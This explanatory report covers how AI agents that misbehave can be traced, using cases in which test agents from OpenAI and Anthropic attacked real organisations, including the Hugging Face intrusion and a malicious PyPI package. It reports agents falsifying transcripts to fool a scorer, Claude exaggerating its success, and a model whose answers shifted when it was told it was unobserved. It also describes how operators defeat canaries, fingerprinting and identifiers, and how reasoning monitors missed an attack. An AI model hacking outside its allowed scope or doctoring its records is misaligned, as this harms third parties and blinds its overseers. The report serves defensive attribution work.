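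A command log also does not show which model wrote the commands or how many copies of it were running. Hugging Face's timeline calls the intruder "the agent", but OpenAI's records later showed that two models had taken part, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model, and that the unreleased model did most of the work.

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines differ. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) says that, in Hugging Face's timeline, the agents first ran a command with full control of the Modal customer's environment at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's report puts the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34, probably because the two companies worked from different records. The gap of a few hours matters little here, but it could matter if investigators were relying on timing to connect two sets of logs.

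### The match on 20 July

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual requests involving accounts connected with the package server. The requests came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating, responders found that an earlier test run had used a file stored publicly at Organization 1. The file led them to the account where agents had been storing stolen material, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there. They called Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced.

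The two companies then found three connections between their investigations:

1. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its response to the intrusion.
2. The name of OpenAI's package server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
3. So had the same storage account at Organization 1.

OpenAI announced the next day that its models were responsible. Finding the source had taken nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face and four days from Hugging Face's announcement.

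Each connection on its own could have had an innocent explanation. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, so another intruder could have found them too. The storage account's credentials were also public. But it is very unlikely that an unrelated intruder used the same credentials and storage account and also left the name of OpenAI's server.

These connections were strong evidence that the companies were investigating the same operation, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's agents had carried it out, because an outside hacker who had broken into both companies could have left all three. OpenAI could rule out an outside hacker by using its transcripts, which recorded each agent's commands and reasoning during the test. Wijk and colleagues later examined about 1,300 of these transcripts and confirmed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's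 admission is also more convincing because the company had an obvious interest in finding another culprit.

### What the server name could prove by itself

If Hugging Face had noticed the server name before OpenAI called, there would have been several possible explanations for it. OpenAI was a customer, so its machines could have had ordinary reasons to contact Hugging Face. If the name was clearly part of the attack, OpenAI's agents might have been responsible, but so might a hacker who had taken over the server to hide behind it, as Park Jin Hyok's group did with other people's machines. The hacker might also have been attacking OpenAI at the same time, or have planted the name to frame OpenAI.

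Suppose the server name had a likelihood ratio of 45, like the hacking group's marks in the earlier invented example. Nobody had publicly reported a developer's test breaking into another company, so an investigator might reasonably have started with odds of 1 to 500 for that explanation. The server name would raise those odds to 45 to 500, a probability of about 8%.

That would have been enough to justify calling OpenAI and asking it to check its logs, which would have done almost no harm if the suspicion was wrong. It would not have been enough to justify a public accusation, let alone retaliation by a government. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. Officials might then have had only the server name as evidence, and the company that could explain it might have had good reason to say nothing.

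### How far OpenAI's records can be trusted

The attribution relies heavily on the transcripts, which the agents had tried hard to falsify. Many believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way. They looked for ways to edit or delete the record, and found a way to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it small-scale.

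OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitoring systems. The two findings may be compatible, because a log can accurately record the command an agent gave even if the agent has secretly changed what that command does. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. The falsification casts little doubt on who attacked Hugging Face, since Hugging Face's own logs recorded the attack's effects and the agents' messages to one another were stored separately. But investigators should not rely on a transcript alone if the agent had a reason to alter it.

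The outside check by Wijk and colleagues was also limited, and it did not cover how OpenAI had traced the intrusion. They spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much text that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Anthropic's three incidents

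OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar incidents, starting on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and that the incidents involved six of them. The earliest incidents dated from April.

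In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, everything was a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, Claude could reach the internet without having to break out of the test environment.

The most serious incident accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. The model took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

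In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 computers downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, but this did not lead anyone to identify Claude as the source.

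In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its report three days later, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the activity. They might never have learned of it if Anthropic had not looked. Even if they had found the traces, they would have had little reason to suspect an Anthropic test.

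### The search that missed one

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, Anthropic found some that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. That brought the total to seven runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its testing, training and other internal work. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Anthropic was relying on one of its own models to find misconduct by its models, but finding all the known cases is some evidence that the search worked.

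Anthropic also changed its explanation of Claude's behaviour. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it said that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account. To test that account, it restarted Mythos 5 partway through the PyPI incident and changed the evidence. The model usually carried on even when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Detectives cannot rerun a human suspect's decisions. Anthropic also questioned the model afterwards, but its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

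None of this changed the conclusion about which model had acted. The evidence for that was stronger than the evidence about why it acted, as is also the case with human hackers.

METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents was due to last at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a different review based only on a risk report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could also veto the review's publication, so it is not an independent check of the incidents.

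### Comparing the cases

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with some safety filters off and, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, deliberately gives them internet access. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper, which found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test attempts between 25 and 28 July. The agents targeted real people and organisations but did not succeed. In at least some of the tests, the institute was operating a model developed by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.

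| Incident | Who noticed first | Who identified the source | Time from the first attack | Decisive records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 9 days | Matching credentials, server name and storage account, then OpenAI's transcripts |
| Three Claude incidents, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic's transcripts |
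| Claude incident, January | Anthropic | Anthropic | About seven months | Anthropic's transcripts |
| AISI's tests, July | AISI | AISI | 11 days at most | AISI's records of its tests |

Hugging Face was the only victim known to have noticed an intrusion before the organisation running the test did. Its investigation helped confirm the match, but OpenAI would probably have made the connection without it. OpenAI's alert was unrelated to Hugging Face's announcement, and the stolen credentials would have led OpenAI to call Hugging Face anyway. Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face would have had a detailed account of what the agents did but only weak evidence of where they came from.

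In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, identification depended on the developer keeping logs, choosing to search them and telling the victim what it found. AISI's case shows that an operator with its own logs can do the same. Luck also mattered, since an unrelated alert led OpenAI to the connection, and Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its case.

These cases do not show how often such intrusions happen, because they leave out any that no developer looked for or that a developer did not disclose. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations. That result and Anthropic's wider search suggest that serious cases are rare in tests whose records have been checked, but they provide no evidence about agents that private operators run on their own hardware.

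### An AI with no developer, or one that hides

If a private operator had attacked Hugging Face with an open-weight model, no AI company would have had transcripts to search. The operator might have had some but probably wouldn't have handed them over. Investigators would have started with what Hugging Face had on 16 July.

Without OpenAI's help, investigators would still have had leads. Modal and Organization 1 might have kept records of the machines that connected to the hijacked application and the storage account, and police could have asked a court for them. Those records might have led to OpenAI, though the agents had also passed traffic through other public services, and investigators would have needed records from each. The Hugging Face case shows that a developer's cooperation can identify an AI agent quickly, but investigators got that cooperation before anyone had to try without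 it, so the case does not show that they would fail on their own.

An AI that was hiding from investigators would be harder to identify than any of these agents. OpenAI's agents encrypted many of their commands, but they left logs on the intermediate machine and left stolen credentials in a storage account that OpenAI could find. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. A more careful agent could have deleted the logs it controlled and used a different account for each victim. If it had copied its weights to hardware elsewhere, the developer's records would not have covered anything it did afterwards.

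A developer can also have the right transcripts and misread them. Anthropic tested monitoring systems that look for dangerous behaviour partly by reading a model's reasoning. These systems would have caught the other incidents Anthropic tested but missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Mythos 5 was apparently not trying to fool a monitor. Searching for what an agent did, such as contacting a public IP address, avoids this weakness, provided that the agent cannot alter the record of its network traffic.

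## Can an AI agent's activity be traced to a model, an account and an operator?

OpenAI and Anthropic could identify their own agents by searching the transcripts they had kept. An outside investigator has no transcripts and may not know which company to ask. They can try to recognise the model from its behaviour, find the account used to run it, and work out who controls that account. Researchers have become good at recognising models and have a promising way to find accounts, but identifying the person behind an account still depends mostly on ordinary detective work and the operator's mistakes.

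### Recognising a model by its habits

The simplest way to identify an agent's model is to ask the agent. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked each of 25 models ten times which model it was, and only 8% of the answers were right. One DeepSeek model said all ten times that it was GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model.

Questions without a right answer work much better. When Yan and colleagues asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow, 20 times each, the same DeepSeek model and one of the Qwen models always picked red, while Claude Sonnet 5 and a version of GPT-5.6 always picked blue. CAPTA uses preferences like these. In place of the usual test for telling people from software, a website shows a visiting agent some multiple-choice questions, which the agent answers to continue its task. The site then compares the answers with a table of how often each known model picks each option.

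The comparison uses likelihood ratios. A model that never picked blue in 20 trials might still pick it later, so CAPTA adds one to every count before calculating the frequencies. With seven colours to choose from, a model that picked blue every time gets a probability of 21/27 for blue, and a model that never picked it gets 1/27. The answer "blue" is therefore 21 times as probable from Claude Sonnet 5 as from the DeepSeek model. Two questions that separated the models equally well would together give a ratio of 441, if the answers were independent.

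Most questions separate models less clearly. Even after Yan and colleagues improved the options, a single question identified the right model out of seven only 67% of the time on average. Ten questions together identified the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials. The most common errors were mix-ups between closely related models, such as Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

In those trials the researchers queried the models directly. In a separate test, they ran seven of the models inside four popular agent programs and had each agent look up the weather. The method then identified the right model 94.1% of the time from ten answers and 99.7% of the time from thirty. Accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 inside OpenClaw, one of the four programs, at 67.1% with ten answers. OpenClaw includes a warning to the model not to trust outside content, which may have changed the model's choices.

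The model investigators are trying to identify may also be missing from the table. Yan and colleagues removed five of the 25 models and set the method to wrongly reject about 5% of the known ones. It correctly rejected the missing models 89.9% of the time and otherwise attributed their answers to the wrong model. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased model, so no outsider could have had a record of its preferences.

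Yan and colleagues present CAPTA as a danger because a malicious website could use it to choose an attack that works on a particular model. An investigator could use the same questions, but only while the agent is still active and has a reason to answer. After an intrusion, the investigator can examine only the agent's past actions.

An agent's actions can also identify its model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tested agents that use a web browser and reports that a classifier, given only what the agents did on the page and when, picked the right model about ten times as often as chance would. The classifier relied heavily on timing, but after retraining on delayed actions it used other habits, such as where the agent clicked. A classifier trained on one task did poorly on another, although training it on several tasks from the same website helped. This seriously limits the method's use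 to investigators, because an intrusion may look nothing like the training tasks.

*AgentTrace* (2026) instead uses an agent's failures to identify its model. Language models split text into chunks called tokens, and each model family does this differently. An awkward string of characters may therefore cause errors in one family but not another. How the agent then tries to correct its mistake helps to distinguish models within a family.

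All of these habits can be copied to some degree. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a method that lets a provider tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. A match may therefore be planted evidence, like the Lazarus header in Olympic Destroyer.

### An argument that identification is impossible

In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue that investigators often cannot identify a model from its output, even with unlimited data. They treat each model as a formal language, the set of all texts it can produce. In their setup, an investigator sees texts from an unknown model one at a time and, after each text, guesses which model wrote them.

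The test of success is identification in the limit, which comes from work Gold published in 1967. The investigator succeeds by settling on the right model after a finite number of texts and never changing the answer. The texts can arrive in any order, as long as every text the model can produce eventually appears.

Suppose models can write only strings of the letter x. Model 1 can write only "x", Model 2 can write "x" and "xx", Model 3 can write up to three x's, and so on without end. Another model, Unlimited, can write strings of any length. An investigator sees "x", "xx" and "xxx". Model 3 could have written all three strings, but so could Model 4 or Unlimited.

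No strategy works for every model on the list. An investigator who always names the smallest model that fits will eventually be right about any numbered model, but if the source is Unlimited, longer strings will keep arriving and the investigator will never settle on an answer. An investigator who decides at some point that the source must be Unlimited will be wrong if it is a numbered model that has already written its longest string.

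Cebrian and colleagues think real models create the same difficulty because people can fine-tune them (train them further on chosen data). Whatever texts investigators have collected, someone could in theory have fine-tuned a narrow model to produce exactly those texts.

The difficulty disappears if the list of suspects is finite and no two models can produce exactly the same set of texts. If the only suspects are Models 1 to 3, "xxx" must have come from Model 3. If "xxx" never appears, an investigator who names the smallest model that fits the texts seen so far will still settle on the right one.

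But real models differ more in how often they write particular texts than in which texts they can write. Cebrian and colleagues therefore construct two models, here called A and B, that can both write every string of x's but with different probabilities. A writes a string with an odd number of x's half the time, while B does so five-sixths of the time. Since the texts can arrive in any order, an adversary can present each string once, from shortest to longest. This sequence is the same for both models, so the investigator can never tell them apart.

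The proof works only because the adversary hides how often each string occurs. Cebrian and colleagues accept that the frequencies could distinguish the models if the texts were a random sample. In fact a small sample would be enough. An even string is three times as probable from A as from B, and an odd string is 0.6 times as probable. If 20 strings arrive and half of them are even:

LR = 3¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357

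Cebrian and colleagues say their setting is the most favourable one for investigators, so failure there implies failure in practice. The investigator does eventually see everything, but an adversary chooses the order, and real investigators often do better than that. Someone publishing propaganda can choose which of a model's texts to release, which is close to what the proof assumes. But in an intrusion, the victim's logs may contain thousands of the agent's actions, in roughly the proportions the agent took them. CAPTA even lets the investigator choose the questions. Investigators also don't need certainty to act, and a ratio of 357 could easily justify a call to a developer.

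The number of candidate models is a more practical worry. Cebrian and colleagues counted 359 language models and 112 datasets by January 2025. If people could fine-tune each open-weight model on any one dataset, there would be 113 possible versions of each, counting the original. The total exceeded 30,000 and was doubling about every six months. Allowing fine-tuning on two datasets at once raised it to about a million.

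Most of those variants do not exist, and many would behave enough like the original for investigators to recognise the model family. But Yan and colleagues note that a fine-tuned model may count as a different model if its preferences change enough. An operator with an open-weight model could fine-tune it to avoid recognition, while a customer using a closed model through its provider has much less control over how it behaves.

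### What the name of a model is worth

Identifying the model does not identify the account that used it, just as identifying the make of a shoe does not identify its wearer. If a million accounts use the same model, even a perfect identification of the model leaves a million accounts to consider.

Identifying the model behind an agent tells investigators whom to ask for records. If the agent runs on Claude, Anthropic or a cloud company that offers Claude probably has them. Identifying an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 is less helpful, because it may run on any of several providers' servers or on the operator's own machine. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* warns that evidence for a model family does not prove which version was running or which service supplied it.

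### Planting something for the provider to find

Even the right provider may not be able to find the right account from a victim's description. A report that some agent attacked a server at 3:15 may match thousands of sessions. (A session is one continuous run of an agent or conversation.) Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the victim's records to the provider's with a canary, distinctive content that the agent reads and passes on to its model:

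1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places the canary where the agent will read it.
2. It records when the agent read the canary.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow range of times to the providers that might be running the model.
4. Each provider searches its own records from that period and ranks the sessions that match.

The provider can then warn the account holder, suspend the account, or disclose it in response to a legal order. It does not have to reveal anything about other customers' sessions.

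Placing a canary is easy if the agent answers messages or telephone calls. Otherwise, investigators have to predict where it will go next, for example by noticing that it is attacking a company's computers in sequence. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the canary, so they learn nothing, but they don't implicate anyone else.

A lexical canary is an exact string of characters, such as a made-up reference number in a customer support message. An unrelated session is extremely unlikely to contain the same long random string, so a match is very strong evidence. In Chocron and colleagues' tests, the search found every reference code they put in a conversation and every random code they planted in a server's responses, when nothing filtered the agent's input.

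However, ordinary software can destroy the string. An agent may summarise a web page before passing it to the model, or mishear a number during a call. An operator who wants to avoid attribution can also have another program reword everything the agent reads.

A semantic canary is a signal in the meaning or style of what an investigator says, so it survives rewording. On the telephone, an investigator might sound angry and keep returning to a particular subject. Many callers do one of these things, so investigators secretly choose a combination. In the conversation tests, they could choose five properties from a list of 30, which gives 142,506 combinations. The provider used a classifier to look for the chosen properties and counted a session as a match if it found at least three of the five.

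### How well canaries resist an operator who knows about them

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in computer-generated conversations, on real web pages, and with an agent attempting 15 hacking challenges. These are the results with five canaries:

| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Found with no filtering | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions or pages wrongly matched |
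|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the operator knows the full list of possible canaries and rewrites every one it finds. This defeated most of the canaries in conversations, where each property appeared in only a few places. Using nine canaries helped a great deal, and the search then found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations.

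Filtering also makes the agent worse at its job. In the nine-canary test, targeted rewriting doubled the length of messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers. In separate hacking tests with six canaries, it reduced the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%. An operator could instead discard anything that seems to contain enough canaries, but this would also discard 84% of ordinary conversations, which contain many of the same properties.

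These results may be somewhat optimistic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text. The hacking agent also faced practice challenges rather than a real company's network.

Even a low false-match rate can flag many unrelated sessions. Suppose 10,000 conversations are under way when the agent reads a canary. With a false-match rate of 1.5%, the provider would flag about 150 unrelated sessions along with the agent's. Investigators could repeat the process with fresh canaries. If the errors were independent, only about two of the 150 would match again, while the agent's session would match both times in about 93% of cases. Chocron and colleagues want providers to review matches before acting on them, and one match on meaning or style would be a poor reason to suspend a customer.

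The protocol also needs an honest provider that keeps records and searches the right ones. If Hugging Face had planted a canary in the datasets that OpenAI's agents opened, the canary would probably have ended up in OpenAI's transcripts, but OpenAI would have had to search records of its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts to find it. When an operator runs an open-weight model on private hardware, there is no provider to do the search.

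### An espionage campaign attributed from account records

Providers can sometimes find a malicious account without waiting for a victim's report. Anthropic did so in September 2025, when it detected the campaign Conscia describes against about 30 organisations. The intruders used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and AI agents carried out 80–90% of the campaign, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). In November, Anthropic announced with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group, which it called GTG-1002.

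Anthropic could see instructions for attacks on many victims, while each victim could see only the attack on its own network. Those instructions are good evidence that certain accounts were part of one campaign. But connecting the campaign to a government requires evidence about the people using the accounts, and Anthropic published little such evidence that outsiders could check.

Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out the IP addresses, file hashes and similar details that companies normally publish so that others can look for the same intruder. The criticism matters most for the link to China, because nobody outside Anthropic could repeat its analysis of the accounts, whereas outsiders could check Kaspersky's work on Olympic Destroyer. It matters less for the claim that the intruders used Claude, since Anthropic had direct records of that and was admitting that criminals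 had misused its product. A sceptic could say that the admission also advertised how capable the product was.

Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its success and claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. An agent's transcript may therefore describe a break-in that never happened, so investigators need to compare it with the victim's logs.

An intruder can also divide the work among AI providers so that none of them sees all of it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attacker who used both Claude and OpenAI's models to compromise Mexican government bodies and water utilities. Researchers discovered the compromise in February 2026. Investigators would have needed records from both companies to reconstruct the whole attack.

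### The intruder who left his logs behind

In June 2026 the security research group OALABS obtained an intruder's own record of his work, which investigators rarely have. He had broken into a stranger's server and run Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex on it. The owner noticed, copied the intruder's entire working folder and gave it to OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the folder held more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. The sessions included the intruder's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning.

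If a provider had matched a canary to the Claude account, the match would have led investigators to the wrong person, a software developer who used Claude to build websites. On 2 February 2026 somebody broke into the developer's server, and two weeks later the intruder copied the whole Claude installation to another machine.

Thieves can also get such access through breaches at software companies. In October 2026, a breach at OpenCode, which makes an AI-assisted programming tool, may have exposed the keys that 1.4% of its users used to reach AI providers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Anyone with a working key can run a model at the customer's expense and under the customer's name.

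The recovered logs revealed much more about the intruder. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he asked Claude to edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location and education. He also confirmed his home IP address while using the agent to investigate a possible break-in on one of his own machines. OALABS concluded from these and other clues that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa.

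The résumé alone would not have been enough, because the logs contained two people's sessions and the résumé might have been the developer's. OALABS separated the two users by putting their sessions in chronological order. The home address also helped, because it came up separately, for a different reason.

The logs also contained evidence of intent, which a prosecutor would normally have to infer from what a hacker did. The intruder told the agents that he was running authorised security tests, as a legitimate tester would. But he then had Claude estimate how much ransom the stolen data might bring, and Claude ranked the victims in a report called "Goldmine".

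They also showed how much he relied on Claude. His instructions were often as vague as "recon this", and Claude worked out how to find and exploit the weaknesses. An analyst with only the victims' logs might have looked for somebody much more experienced.

Programs such as Claude Code save these records on the machine where they run, so OALABS's find was not unique. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, has collected many such logs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed them online, so the collection overrepresents careless people. A careful intruder can delete the files on a machine he controls, but not the provider's copy. If he runs the model himself, there may be no other copy.

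### MJ Rathbun

Nobody obtained such records after an AI agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. An account named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and he rejected it because it came from an AI agent. The account replied with a link to a post accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) identified the account as an agent running on OpenClaw, partly from the crab and lobster symbols on its profile, which people associate with that software.

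Shambaugh (2026), the target of the attack described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, could see everything the agent did in public but not who was running it. He used its public records to show that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours after starting. No person works like that, so the pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work. It is much weaker evidence of whether a person had told the software to attack him.

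Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and to prove they controlled the agent by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

The operator came forward within days, but anonymously. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised, described the project as a "social experiment" and denied having ordered or read the post before the agent published it. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on a separate virtual machine and switched between several providers' models so that no single company would see everything. This precaution took little effort and would have made any one provider's records less useful to search.

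In a later post under the same title, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's posts looked machine-written and appeared too quickly for a person to have done the research, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different style of apostrophe. But the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time during the 59 hours and had an obvious reason to deny doing so.

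These odds are one well-informed person's judgment. The agent's private logs might have settled the question, as the recovered sessions did for OALABS. The operator instead released the file that set out the agent's personality, which included lines such as "Don't stand down". Shambaugh had no way to check that the file was complete or genuine.

Shambaugh could not trace the agent, which he called "untraceable", but the police might have been able to. GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, may have had login records, and the AI providers probably had payment details. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, to avoid starting a witch hunt. The case fits Lindsay's prediction that small attacks will often remain anonymous.

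Investigators could also have placed a canary easily, because the agent read comments that strangers left on its pages. Two readers of Shambaugh's blog reported that people trying to stop the agent had filled those pages with a string that makes Claude refuse to continue. Investigators could have posted a reference number in the same way and asked each provider to look for it.

### Identifiers and decoys

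After the attack, Shambaugh called for rules that would let people trace agents to their operators. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) had already proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, somewhat like an aircraft's registration. Investigators could use it to look up information about the system and find out whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses connecting agents to the legal identities of the people or companies behind them.

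Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend starting with critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. An agent contacting such a company would present a lasting credential that the company could verify cryptographically, and the company would record the visit. The researchers want governments to require or reward this, and to agree on common standards before companies settle on incompatible ones. They also recommend research into protecting privacy, since a credential that follows an agent everywhere could reveal a lot about its user.

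An identifier works well when an operator is honest but careless. If a company's agent overwhelms a website with requests, the website can call the company. An operator who wants to hide will leave the identifier out, unless the website refuses to deal with agents that lack one. Even then, the agent could pose as a human visitor or use a stolen identifier, as the intruder in OALABS's case used a stolen Claude installation. It could also bypass the check by exploiting a software flaw. MJ Rathbun's operator tried to stay anonymous and would probably not have registered voluntarily.

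Identifiers may still help to catch agents that lack them. If most legitimate agents identify themselves, a security team can concentrate on the automated visitors that don't. This depends on nearly everyone taking part, which may be years away.

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that works without the agent's cooperation. It has no ordinary users, so anyone who uses it is probably an intruder. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose honeypots designed to attract AI agents and record how they behave. They think researchers know almost nothing about the typical signs of a malicious agent, and want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on those signs.

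A honeypot is a good place to use the other methods, although watching an agent there does not reveal who operates it. The honeypot's login page could include questions like CAPTA's to identify the model, and its files could contain canaries. A file that sends an alert when opened would give a provider the exact time it needs to search for the account, and the police could then investigate the account's holder.

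The agent has to find the honeypot and mistake it for something worth attacking. An agent that chooses its targets carefully or recognises decoys may never enter. Investigators would also have to keep the decoy realistic while adding enough distinctive content to make a match persuasive.

If the agent runs on private hardware, a honeypot can still record its methods and perhaps identify its model. But no provider will have a matching session or an account to suspend, so investigators would have to find the machine.

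## Can a rogue AI be located through its hardware, electricity and money?

Every AI runs on machines that sit in a building, draw electricity and belong to someone. Investigators who cannot identify an agent from its behaviour or a provider's records may still find its hardware. Their chances depend largely on how much hardware the agent uses.

### How much hardware an AI needs

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. These are usually accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and draws up to 700 watts. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and store each one in a single byte:

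1,000 GB / 80 GB = 12.5, so at least 13 accelerators

13 × 700 W ≈ 9 kW

An electric shower draws about as much power. The model's true draw is somewhat higher, because it also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the rest of the computer uses power too.

Some open-weight models are now larger than this. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). At one byte each, its parameters would fill 35 H100s drawing about 25 kW. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 GB of memory and draws up to 1.4 kW, so ten would hold the model and draw up to 14 kW.

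Serving many users takes far more computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out.

A rogue AI may also need much less hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, could break into a simple practice server and install a copy of itself there. The model ran on one older accelerator that rents for $1–2 an hour.

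If a rogue AI controlled 10,000 accelerators, each drawing 1.4 kW including cooling and the rest of the server, they would draw 14 MW in total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar figure per accelerator, about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each. The 10,000 accelerators could hold about 285 copies of Kimi K3's weights, and each copy could run many agents at once.

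### Which sizes stand out

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how inspectors could find hidden data centres under an international AI treaty. It assumes about 1 kW per accelerator, a little less than the figure above.

| Accelerators | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Has chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
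| 10,000 | 10 MW | Has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for so small a building |

Satellite images can reveal the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test images and missed the four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

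An electricity company would notice installations of roughly the same sizes. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check individually. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses have loads similar to 0.1 MW. The electricity use of the 13 accelerators in the first calculation would not stand out.

These methods have worked on companies. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. But most of those companies were presumably not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think someone who was trying could perhaps conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 accelerators, though the larger number would be difficult.

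Investigators may do better to look for a data centre while it is being built. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a very large undersea data centre is technically possible. Building one would require a pressure vessel from one of a small number of manufacturers and a cable-laying ship that others can track. Once built, it would be much harder to detect.

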